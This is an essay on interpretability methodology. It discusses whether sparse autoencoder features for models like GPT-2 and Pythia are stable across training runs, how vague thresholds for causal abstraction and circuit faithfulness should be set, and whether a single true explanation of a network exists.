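A layer of GPT-2 small produces 768 numbers at each position in a text, but it seems to carry information about far more than 768 things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rebuilds those numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a "latent" or "feature", is a direction in activation space.

1. The encoder takes the activations x and gives each dictionary entry an activity. Most activities are zero, and usually none is negative.
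2. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its activity and adds up the results and a constant. The total is the reconstruction x̂.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce a loss.

If f is the list of activities, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty for using many entries, often the sum of the activities, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A popular variant called TopK replaces the penalty by keeping only the k largest activities. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, the value of λ or k, and a random seed that sets the dictionary's starting values, and none of these choices is a fact about the network under study.

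### Red squares

Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The training pictures show red squares, red circles and blue squares. One dictionary has an entry for each colour and each shape, and another has an entry for each kind of picture.

| | "Red", "blue", "square", "circle" | "Red square", "red circle", "blue square" |
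|---|---|---|
| Entries | 4 | 3 |
| Error on the training pictures | 0 | 0 |
| Active entries per picture | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activities | 2 | 1.41 |
| Lowest possible error on a blue circle | 0 | 1 |

Both dictionaries have the same error on the training pictures, but with any penalty weight λ above zero, the dictionary of combinations has the lower loss, because its penalty is 1.41λ rather than 2λ. The dictionary of separate colours and shapes is better at reconstructing a blue circle. The closest the combinations can get is an equal mixture of "red circle" and "blue square", which leaves half of the activation's squared length unexplained. This difference did not affect the loss because the training set contained no blue circles.

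*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) discusses an example with nine pictures, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can rebuild all nine pictures perfectly if its entries are the separate colours and shapes, but if they are six of the combinations, three pictures are rebuilt badly. With nine entries, the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. A researcher who enlarges the dictionary may therefore get a different description of the same network.

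### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Each had a dictionary of 32,768 entries and was trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A pair counted as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

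Only 42% of the dictionary entries were shared. Across nine runs with different seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, shared 30% of them. Many of the unshared entries still seemed meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar entry in the other run had a similarity of 0.10.

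In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported much better agreement. Their measure is the average similarity of the paired directions:

PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|,

where aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the directions in pair i and n is the number of pairs. TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Common entries agreed best, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active ones and 0.51 for the rarest.

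An average similarity of 0.80 can't be compared directly with 42%, because it doesn't mean that 80% of the entries were shared. But agreement seems to have been higher, since 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, studied a different part of the model, and picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries and longer training increase overlap.

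In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each entry reappeared in the other runs. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares several of the types they tested, each with 16,384 entries. The ReLU type penalizes the sum of activities.

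| Type | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Researchers can get more agreement between runs by allowing fewer active entries, but the reconstruction is then worse. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) saw agreement drop more sharply in a smaller model. With 64 active entries, 64% of the dictionary reappeared in both of two other runs, but with 256 only 3% did, partly because most of that dictionary was hardly ever active. They could also predict fairly well from a single run which entries would reappear. Entries with many close neighbours reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

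The studies disagree about which type is most consistent. Song and colleagues ranked TopK above ReLU, whose dictionaries had many rarely active entries. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. The ranking evidently depends on details of training or measurement, so we can't yet infer much about the networks from it.

Two runs can also learn similar dictionaries but use them differently. If a dictionary contained all seven toy entries, one encoder could rebuild a red square from "red" and "square" and another from "red square" alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that some dictionaries always allow such alternatives. In their comparison of TopK runs on Pythia-160M, paired directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but of the entries active in either run on the same text, only about 40%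 were active in both. Allowing negative activities raised these figures to 0.87 and 63%.

### Poor training or a free choice of axes

Some disagreement between seeds comes from imperfect training. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the loss having many local optima, which are settings that no small change can improve. Nelson and colleagues got almost perfect agreement by using a more powerful encoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. The same encoder reconstructed Pythia's activations more accurately than the others but made agreement worse. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation.

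A theorem adapted by Song and colleagues also guarantees agreement under ideal conditions. Two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their entries, if both rebuild a suitable set of examples perfectly and no two sparse sets of activities give the same reconstruction. If k entries are active at once, the number of examples in the theorem is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k entries. For 16,384 entries with 40 active, that is more than 10²⁴⁰. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee agreement for any dictionary of realistic size, though far fewer examples may be enough in practice.

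Training runs can disagree even when the data has a definite set of true features. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 entries for artificial data with 80 true features, its entries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the entries from two runs matched each other with an average of only 0.77. Each run could use the 80 spare entries differently.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text to 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments), the share of unstable entries fell, then levelled off at about 8%. These entries had little effect on the model's predictions, and removing many of them did less harm than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Although their individual directions rarely reappeared, together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run.

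Entries can change from run to run when features lie in the same plane, because different pairs of axes can each locate every point in it. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. This mechanism could explain the unstable entries in GPT-2, though the experiment doesn't prove that it explains all of them.

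A similar choice arises for concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model represents ages, temperatures and colours along curved surfaces. A dictionary can cover such a surface with overlapping patches, and another training run may place the patches elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues consider both results valid and propose treating the whole surface as the unit of analysis.

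Interventions can show whether the choice of axes or patches is arbitrary. If the later layers responded to one direction in a plane but not to the perpendicular one, the dictionary with an entry along the first direction would describe the network better, and this would be an empirical discovery. If the later layers used every direction in the plane equally, no experiment would single out a pair of axes, and the choice would be conceptually indeterminate. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one value of a concept to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output also changed gradually. The boundaries between patches for these concepts therefore probably come from the autoencoder.

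### When the dictionary grows

In an early experiment at Anthropic, a small dictionary had one entry for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had separate entries for the letters, the digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It casts doubt on the hope of finding "canonical" units, which Leask and colleagues define as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts).

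Leask and colleagues tested dictionaries for GPT-2 small for completeness by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the error fell, the entry had added information the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure" with no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 where that entry was active and 2.70 elsewhere. Other entries in the larger dictionaries repeated information the smaller ones already had, and some resembled several of a smaller dictionary's entries, as "red square" resembles both "red" and "square".

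Researchers tested whether dictionary entries can be broken into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The parts are informative: given only descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model could pick the entry out of five candidates 73% of the time. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest may be error, or it may be information that the parts leave out, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

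Splitting is also weak evidence about how the network organises information. The narrower entries may reflect structure in the network, but as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, they may also lower the autoencoder's loss without recovering any additional features. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that when the penalty is the sum of activities, an optimal dictionary never contains an entry that is active only when another entry is. "Digits in base64" is active only when "base64" is, so such a dictionary cannot contain both, even if the network has a direction for each, and the broad entry has to change or disappear. As such a dictionary becomes extremely wide, it keeps dividing the data until every direction in which an activation points has its own entry.

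### The case for one preferred set

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a preferred set may exist despite these results. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a list, or dictionary, of M, and the inputs include every combination of K directions in widely varying strengths. They prove, under a further condition that keeps sparse sums distinguishable, that no other dictionary can rebuild the activations exactly with fewer than K active entries. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K.

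The toy network is only an apparent exception to the theorem. "Red square" can replace two entries there because the network's pictures always combine colour and shape in equal strength. In a picture with red at strength 1 and square at strength 0.5, "red square" alone would leave a tenth of the activation's squared length unexplained. An exact dictionary with one active entry per picture would need a new entry for every ratio of colour to shape. The theorem therefore applies to language models only if their features vary independently enough, which nobody has established.

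If the theory is right, good dictionaries of any size should contain the most common features, so larger ones should keep many of the entries found in smaller ones. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had counterparts in all five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries, compared with at most 15% for an older method, principal component analysis.

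They also predicted that broad features lost through splitting would return in still larger dictionaries. An entry for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest, so too strict a limit on active entries had probably caused it. The largest dictionary for one model had separate entries for "food", "potatoes" and "hash browns". Dorrell's result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the sum of activities, and these TopK dictionaries have no penalty for activating another entry until they reach the limit.

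These results are good evidence that some features are not just accidents of a training run. They are weaker evidence for a complete preferred set of features, since about 30% of the entries did not persist and a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between entries. The theory also does not determine unique directions when one feature is active only alongside another, as with potatoes and food. In that case, it determines only the inputs on which each entry is active.

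Agreement between seeds would not show that a network has one preferred set. In the toy example, every seed could settle on "red square", "red circle" and "blue square" because every run uses the same penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues partly checked whether the training method causes this agreement by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable entries largely disappeared, so the training method alone does not produce them. But this control cannot show whether the network uses a stable entry as a unit.

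Stronger evidence would require the same entries to appear with different seeds, texts, penalties and types of autoencoder. Larger dictionaries would have to keep these entries and eventually stop adding new ones. Researchers would also have to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs better by changing these entries than by changing split or recombined versions of them. In the toy case, they could show the network a blue circle and replace blue with red inside the network. If the network then treated the picture as a red circle, researchers could have predicted this from the separate colours and shapes but not from the three combinations.

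So far, a levelling off in the number of features has been easiest to find in small networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. In networks with 64 neurons trained on a simple logical task, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, and with a very strong one no features were left. In GPT-2 small, the reconstruction error was still falling when Leask and colleagues doubled the dictionary from 49,152 to 98,304 entries.

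### Choosing a grain

Even a dictionary that passed all these tests might contain both "base64" and "digits in base64". The broad entry is enough to explain why a model continues base64 text with more base64, but explaining why it produces a digit next requires the narrow one. Leask and colleagues likewise recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Once the task is fixed, researchers can test which size works best.

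If no task is specified, two people can agree about every activation and intervention and still disagree about whether base64 text involves one feature, three or four. The number is then conceptually indeterminate, because "feature" does not specify a level of detail or even a kind of object. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers use the word for neurons, directions and parts of circuits. Counts can still be useful for comparisons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* treats a twofold difference in feature count between two networks as informative when the dictionary size and penalty are the same, even though other settings would change both counts.

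## How close a match is close enough

An 80% match with "X + Y first, then Z" doesn't settle whether a layer in the adding version of GPT-2 small implements that algorithm, even after someone has run every possible swap. Philosophers have puzzled over questions like this since the 4th century BC, when Eubulides, by most accounts, first asked how many grains of wheat make a heap.

### From a perfect match to chance

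Imagine 51 networks that all solve the four-input task. Researchers test each one against the comparing algorithm, which checks each pair of inputs separately and then compares the results. They allow only rotations as alignment maps, find the best rotation for each network, and run every interchange intervention. The first network matches the algorithm on 100% of the interventions, the second on 99%, and so on down to the last, which matches on 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a task with two possible answers.

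The first network implements the algorithm and the last one surely does not. Neighbouring networks differ by a single percentage point, which seems too small to matter. But if each network that implements the algorithm is followed by another that does, then applying this rule fifty times implies that the last network implements it too. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the paradox requires a word that is true of the first case in a series and false of the last, and steps between neighbours that seem too small to make a difference.

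Unlike "heap," "implements" has a natural cutoff. Exact causal abstraction allows no mismatches, so under that definition the rule fails at the second network. However, Pîslar and colleagues recount that early researchers who looked for a perfect match found the test too rigid, because one failed swap meant total failure. Anyone who accepts a 99% match instead needs a reason to reject a 98% match.

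A better test would settle some borderline cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, people cannot tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index. He is an "absolute" borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry would settle the question. A network that researchers have tested with a few dozen swaps may be borderline only because they have not run enough of them. In our series they have run all the swaps, so any network that is still borderline is an absolute case. This distinction is close to the one between empirical and conceptual indeterminacy.

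### Three theories of the boundary

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On this view, one network in the series is the last to implement the algorithm, and the tempting rule is false at the step from that network to the next. Suppose the boundary lies between 83% and 82%. According to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, its location depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word "implement", in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Someone who says that the 83% network implements the algorithm would be right only by luck, since they would probably have said the same of the 82% network. Being right by luck doesn't count as knowing, so nobody can know where the boundary is.

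If this is correct, the meaning of "implements" and the network's score together determine an answer for the 80% network, and when two researchers disagree about it, one of them is wrong. Vagueness would then never produce conceptual indeterminacy, which requires that the concepts leave the answer open. It would not produce empirical indeterminacy either, because we would be ignorant of how far the word "implements" extends, and more evidence about the network would not help with that.

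Epistemicism sounds implausible even to its supporters, but it keeps the ordinary logic in which every statement is true or false. Epistemicists also argue that if the first network implements the algorithm and the last does not, someone who bet against each of the fifty steps being the boundary must lose one of those bets. They conclude that we should give each step some small probability of being the boundary. Critics such as Stephen Schiffer answer that the usual rules of probability do not apply to vague statements.

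"Implements" seems a harder case for epistemicism than "heap". Fairly few people use it in this technical sense, and they openly disagree about what it requires, so it is hard to see how their usage could set the threshold at 83% rather than 82%. Epistemicists reply that speakers decide less about meaning than we think. That explains how a boundary could exist without anyone choosing it, but not why we should expect one here.

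Supervaluationists think that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings and that none is uniquely correct. On their view, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. On a third view, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. The table applies all three theories to the claim that a network implements the algorithm. The boundary and the range of cut-offs are invented, and the degrees of truth rise evenly from 0 at chance to 1 at a perfect match.

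| Network's score | Epistemicism, boundary just below 83% | Supervaluationism, cut-offs from 70% to 95% | Degrees of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | true | true | 0.94 |
| 80% | false | neither | 0.60 |
| 60% | false | false | 0.20 |

Under supervaluationism, we can still say quite a lot about the 80% network. "If it implements the algorithm, so does the 85% network" is true at every cut-off. So is "some network is the last to implement the algorithm", although no particular network is the last at every cut-off. Many philosophers find that result hard to accept. The range of acceptable cut-offs also seems vague, because it is unclear why 70% would be acceptable but 69% would not.

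For "implements", the upper end of the range of possible cut-offs causes more trouble than the lower end, because the strict definition requires a 100% match. If that definition is an acceptable sharpening, no network with even one mismatch definitely implements the algorithm. A supervaluationist therefore has to decide whether people who use the strict definition are sharpening the ordinary word or replacing it.

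Degrees of truth give an appealing diagnosis of the paradox. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, when the second part of an "if" statement is less true than the first, the whole statement falls short of full truth by the difference. "This network implements the algorithm" is 0.02 less true of each network than of the one before it, so "if this network implements the algorithm, the next one does" is 0.98 true at every step. We hardly notice a loss of 0.02, but over fifty steps the losses add up to 1, which takes the claim from completely true to completely false.

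The numbers need some justification, though, because we could equally have counted every score above 95% as wholly true. Critics also complain that the theory replaces one sharp line with infinitely many, and Mark Sainsbury remarks that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." We also cannot always rank two cases. One network might match the algorithm well when researchers swap the result for the first pair and badly when they swap the result for the second, while another does the reverse.

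To call the 80% network conceptually indeterminate is to side against epistemicism. I take supervaluationism to fit the idea most directly.

On this view, the gap is in the meaning of the word, so no experiment on the network could fill it. An epistemicist can keep a weaker form of the distinction by saying that no investigation of the network would settle the question. None of the three theories gives a researcher a way to find the boundary.

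### What goes into a score

Our series gave each network a single score, but a real network has many, depending on how researchers test it. Approximate causal abstraction, as Pîslar and colleagues describe it, replaces the exact equation between network and algorithm with a measure of how nearly it holds:

score = S over i from P of Sim(τ(Run(L under i)), Run(H under ω(i))).

Here Sim measures how similar the two results are, P determines how often the researcher tries each intervention i, and S combines the similarities into one number. For IIA, Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and S is the average. Choosing a different Sim, P or S can change the score of the same network.

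The choice of interventions can matter a great deal. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by reducing one layer from 512 units to 256. Each test replaced some of those units' values with values from another image, made the matching change in the original network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

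| How Asiaee reduced the layer | Score when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped | Score when the chance was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merged units using fitted formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Kept units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

All three look like close matches under mild disturbance and poor ones under severe disturbance. The choice of similarity measure also mattered, but only in the severe test. In that test, one simplified network scored 0.674 on a measure that compared only its top answer with the original's, and 0.578 on one that compared the probabilities the two networks gave to every answer.

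The way results are combined can make an even bigger difference. A network with one mismatch in a million swaps has an average score of 99.9999%, but it fails completely if only the worst case counts. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares over thirty measures on ten systems, using known explanations and deliberately broken versions of them. The only measures that reliably told the two apart were based on interventions and also tested the parts that an explanation leaves out. Perfect IIA was not enough, because IIA checks the output and can miss errors in earlier steps.

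Researchers who study circuits usually report "faithfulness". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m measures performance on the task, M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If these score 3.0, 2.75 and 0.5 respectively, the faithfulness is 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. A higher value is not always better. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01, and values above 1 occurred when the omitted neurons mostly worked against the right answer. Fourteen of the 16 circuits reached 0.95. But only 11 passed a second test, in which removing the circuit had to cut the probability of the right word to a fifth or less. Some of the others had backups elsewhere in the model.

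By 2024, ablation methods were already known to affect such scores. The best-known circuit for the task in which Tom gives Ann a drink originally scored 87% on a simpler formula, which divides the circuit's lead for the right name by the model's. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's total lead by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%, while averaging the separate percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

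Sometimes the choice of ablation changes what the circuit has to do. The 2024 paper discusses a small network built from a known program to calculate what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only information about each letter's position. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so a circuit must include the connection to pass. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input preserves the information, because positions are the same in every input, so a circuit can pass without the connection. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether finding positions is part of the task, which examining the network can't determine.

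Newer studies still have to make this choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component and repeats its main experiments with averages. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with averages but acknowledges that the circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in values from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

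### Error in the score

Even after researchers settle on a test, they usually run only a sample of the possible interventions. Asiaee uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how far the sample's average might be from the true one. With n randomly chosen interventions and 95% confidence, the margin is at most √(ln 40 / 2n). A score of 80% from 200 interventions could be off by almost 10 percentage points, and one from 20,000 by about 1. This margin applies when researchers fix the number of interventions in advance. If they keep checking the score and stop when it looks good, they need a method that accounts for the repeated checks, such as the one Asiaee develops.

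More tests shrink the margin of error, but they cannot show how high a score must be to count as close enough. Asiaee restored five circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the model's correct behaviour on the name task returned. The scores ranged from 0.959 to 0.972, with margins of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests. About 100 tests were enough to show that each circuit exceeded 0.90, and between 357 and 1,545 to show that it exceeded 0.95. All five circuits would therefore pass a threshold of 0.95 and fail one of 0.98. Asiaee does not claim that the method shows whether the score measures the right thing.

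Hoeffding's formula covers only the alignment map that the researchers tested, so the margin does not include any error from a poor map.

### A mistake or a different algorithm

Geiger and colleagues raise a problem about networks that match an algorithm almost perfectly. Suppose a network does the four-input task with two shapes and two faces, and each face can have one of ten expressions. Its internal state is correct for 99 of the 100 possible pairs of faces. For the other pair, a smirk followed by a smile, it enters the state it normally has for matching faces and gives the wrong answer. We could say that it runs the comparing algorithm and makes a mistake about this pair. Or we could say that it perfectly runs a slightly different algorithm, whose rule is "the faces match, or the first is a smirk and the second a smile".

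Strictly, the network implements only the algorithm that includes the exception. But if we always chose the algorithm that fits exactly, no network could make a mistake in running its algorithm, and its internal states could not misrepresent anything. Swapping activations will not help us choose between the two descriptions, because once we add to the first that the network goes wrong on this pair, both predict the same results. They differ only in whether the exception is part of the algorithm.

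Geiger and colleagues suggest that whether the match is close enough might depend on the larger system. If that system tends to correct the answer as an error, the comparing algorithm is an ideal towards which the network is moving. We could observe this in a robot that learns from feedback. A network with fixed weights has no such tendency. If its developers retrain it until the exception disappears, the change may only reflect what they wanted.

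They also mention simplicity. With ten expressions, the exception makes the rule noticeably longer, but with only two it may not. If a smile is 1 and a frown is 0, a network that wrongly accepts a smile followed by a frown accepts every pair except a frown followed by a smile. Its rule is "the first value is at least as large as the second", which is hardly more complicated than "the values are equal". Simplicity is a reason to treat the wrong answer as a mistake only when the correct rule is clearly shorter.

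Prediction seems a better guide. If the network confuses smirks with smiles because their activations are similar, it should make more errors when the pictures are blurred and fewer when the expressions are exaggerated. If it accepts a smirk followed by a smile however clear the pictures are, but never the reverse, the exception looks more like a learned rule. These are empirical questions, but if we only want to explain the hundred pairs, and nothing else about how the network works favours either description, the choice between them is conceptually indeterminate. Geiger and colleagues compare this to a familiar question in the philosophy of science, whether an approximation can explain something better than a more accurate account.

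The same problem occurs on a larger scale when the score is low. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a 70% match means that an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading, and we cannot tell from the average alone. In the adding network, for example, a score of 80% could mean that mismatches are scattered over all 1,000 inputs. It could also mean that every swap works within a group of 894 inputs, which covers 799,236 of the million pairs, and that nearly all the remaining swaps fail. In the second case, we could say that the network runs the algorithm on those 894 inputs and does something else on the rest.

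Pîslar and colleagues looked for such groups in a version of GPT-2 small that evaluates short logical expressions. When they required a perfect match, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the 64 possible inputs, while two combinations of algorithms covered 75% and 88%. When they required only an 80% match, single algorithms covered every input. A researcher who accepts 80% can therefore report one algorithm with some errors, while one who requires a perfect match would report several algorithms that each work perfectly on some inputs. A perfect match does not guarantee a better explanation, because an "algorithm" with no steps between the inputs and the answer always matches perfectly but explains nothing.

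### Setting a threshold

Researchers can avoid the vagueness by stipulating a threshold. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls an interpretation "η-faithful" if its output differs from the circuit's by less than η. Once researchers choose η and a way to measure the difference, whether an interpretation qualifies is an empirical question, and laboratories that use the same definition can compare results.

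The definition does not specify η. With a threshold of 95%, a network at 95.1% implements the algorithm and one at 94.9% does not, although the two may behave almost identically. The result also depends on the rest of the test, since Asiaee's simplified networks would pass or fail depending on how many units each test swaps. And stipulating a threshold does not show what "implements" ordinarily means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a two-headed man who loses one head. We could define "decapitate" so that this counts, but that would not settle whether he was decapitated in the ordinary sense. The encyclopedia suggests judging such definitions by whether they are simple, fruitful and close to existing usage, instead of by whether they are true.

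The required match rate can be less arbitrary when it is set for a particular purpose. Suppose an engineer's tool makes 20 swaps in a row and fails if any of them goes wrong, and that mismatches are independent. If each swap works 95% of the time, the tool succeeds on 36% of its runs. If each works 99% of the time, it succeeds on 82%. For 90% of runs to succeed, each swap must work about 99.5% of the time. The engineer still has to decide that 90% is good enough, but engineers often have reasons for deciding how reliable a tool must be.

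On one theory of vagueness, this would not change the meaning of "implements". The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued that whether a vague word applies depends on the speaker's interests, much as a dandelion is a weed to someone with a lawn but not to a farmer who grows dandelions for wine. If "implements" works like this, it already means something like "matches closely enough for our purposes", and the engineer and a researcher who wants a rough forecast can use different thresholds without contradicting each other.

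Researchers can also check whether a conclusion depends on the threshold. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in simple proofs and extracted circuits with different "loss budgets", which limit how much worse a circuit may perform than the whole model. They ranked several ways of preparing a model for further training by the relative size of the resulting circuits. At every budget they tried, the ranking was the same whether they counted two parts of each attention head as one unit or as separate units. If those budgets cover all the reasonable ones, a supervaluationist can accept this finding as true without choosing one.

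## Whether one explanation is the true one

Suppose researchers agree on a threshold and two conflicting explanations of the same behaviour both pass it. Realists think at most one of them matches what the network does. Pluralists suspect the conflict is only apparent and both may be good explanations, while pragmatists care more about which is useful than which is true. Other writers rely on the usual methods for choosing between scientific theories, or ask researchers to state the assumptions that would make an explanation unique. These positions differ on how much further evidence could reduce the indeterminacy.

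### Realism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a form of realism they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. They argue that when a network has learned to handle new inputs, the structures that produce its behaviour already contain an explanation of it, and that a researcher's task is to extract this "ur-explanation". A researcher's account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at every layer. The things it mentions also have to be real. An account in which the aether pushes a bottle and the bottle pushes a pen off a desk gives a cause for every step, but it fails because the aether does not exist.

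Many researchers write as though they hold a similar view. Williams and colleagues quote surveys of the field that describe its goal as finding "the true, disentangled features" or "carving neural networks at their joints". On this view, a good method divides a network into its natural parts.

The main argument for realism comes from the philosopher of science Hilary Putnam, who argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. For example, satellite navigation relies on relativity and works, which is a good reason to think that relativity is approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument first to networks and then to explanations of them. Networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen, so their internal structures probably correspond to real patterns in the world. And if a researcher's explanation predicts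 a network's activations at every layer, including under interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique.

The more often false explanations succeed, the less remarkable the coincidence would be. Suppose ten of 10,000 candidate explanations are roughly true, and a researcher's test passes all ten and 5% of the false ones. About 500 false explanations then pass along with the ten true ones, so an explanation that passes has only about a 2% chance of being true. If the test passed only one false explanation in 100,000, the chance would be about 99%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the tests researchers use may be much too weak.

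A stricter test doesn't help us choose between explanations that make the same predictions. The comparing and copying explanations of the four-input device both predict the output after every intervention, so the argument supports them equally. It can show that a successful explanation has probably captured something real about a network, but not that only one explanation has. The definition of explanatory faithfulness doesn't single one out either, because whether an explanation's steps match the activations depends on the alignment map. If we allowed no map, the only explanation that would match is the straightforward one, which is the full record of the computation.

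They also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it, because people start with different concepts and have different goals. Even tools that seem neutral contain assumptions. Anyone who uses a TopK autoencoder, for instance, assumes that features rarely matter when their activity is small. There could still be a unique ur-explanation if the network performs one definite computation and people need different summaries of it. Few pluralists would deny this, but most disputes about circuits and features are about the summaries.

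A bolder realist would predict that these disputes will disappear too, because researchers with better methods will arrive at the same parts from different starting points. Nearly all the present indeterminacy would then be empirical. The evidence from sparse autoencoders is mixed, since only some dictionary entries reappear when the dictionary size or random seed changes. Even if the methods converged on one explanation, people might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss "alien concepts", which a network relies on but no person could grasp. They conjecture that networks have few or none that matter, but leave the arguments for this to future work.

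### Pluralism

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these levels as the real one. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in a larger mechanism, while another explains the firing by describing ion channels that open and close. Both describe mechanisms, and the smaller parts are no more real than the larger ones. If networks are similar, it is a problem that features split in larger dictionaries only for someone who expects a single correct list of features.

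Accounts at different levels complement each other because they can all be true of the same network. Once two accounts specify which behaviour they cover and in how much detail, they conflict if they could not both be true of any one network. "Llama 3.1 8B needs this plane to carry" and "Llama 3.1 8B carries without this plane" conflict whatever anyone's purposes are, and deleting the plane gave evidence against the first. A researcher whose explanation fails such a test cannot defend it as a different perspective.

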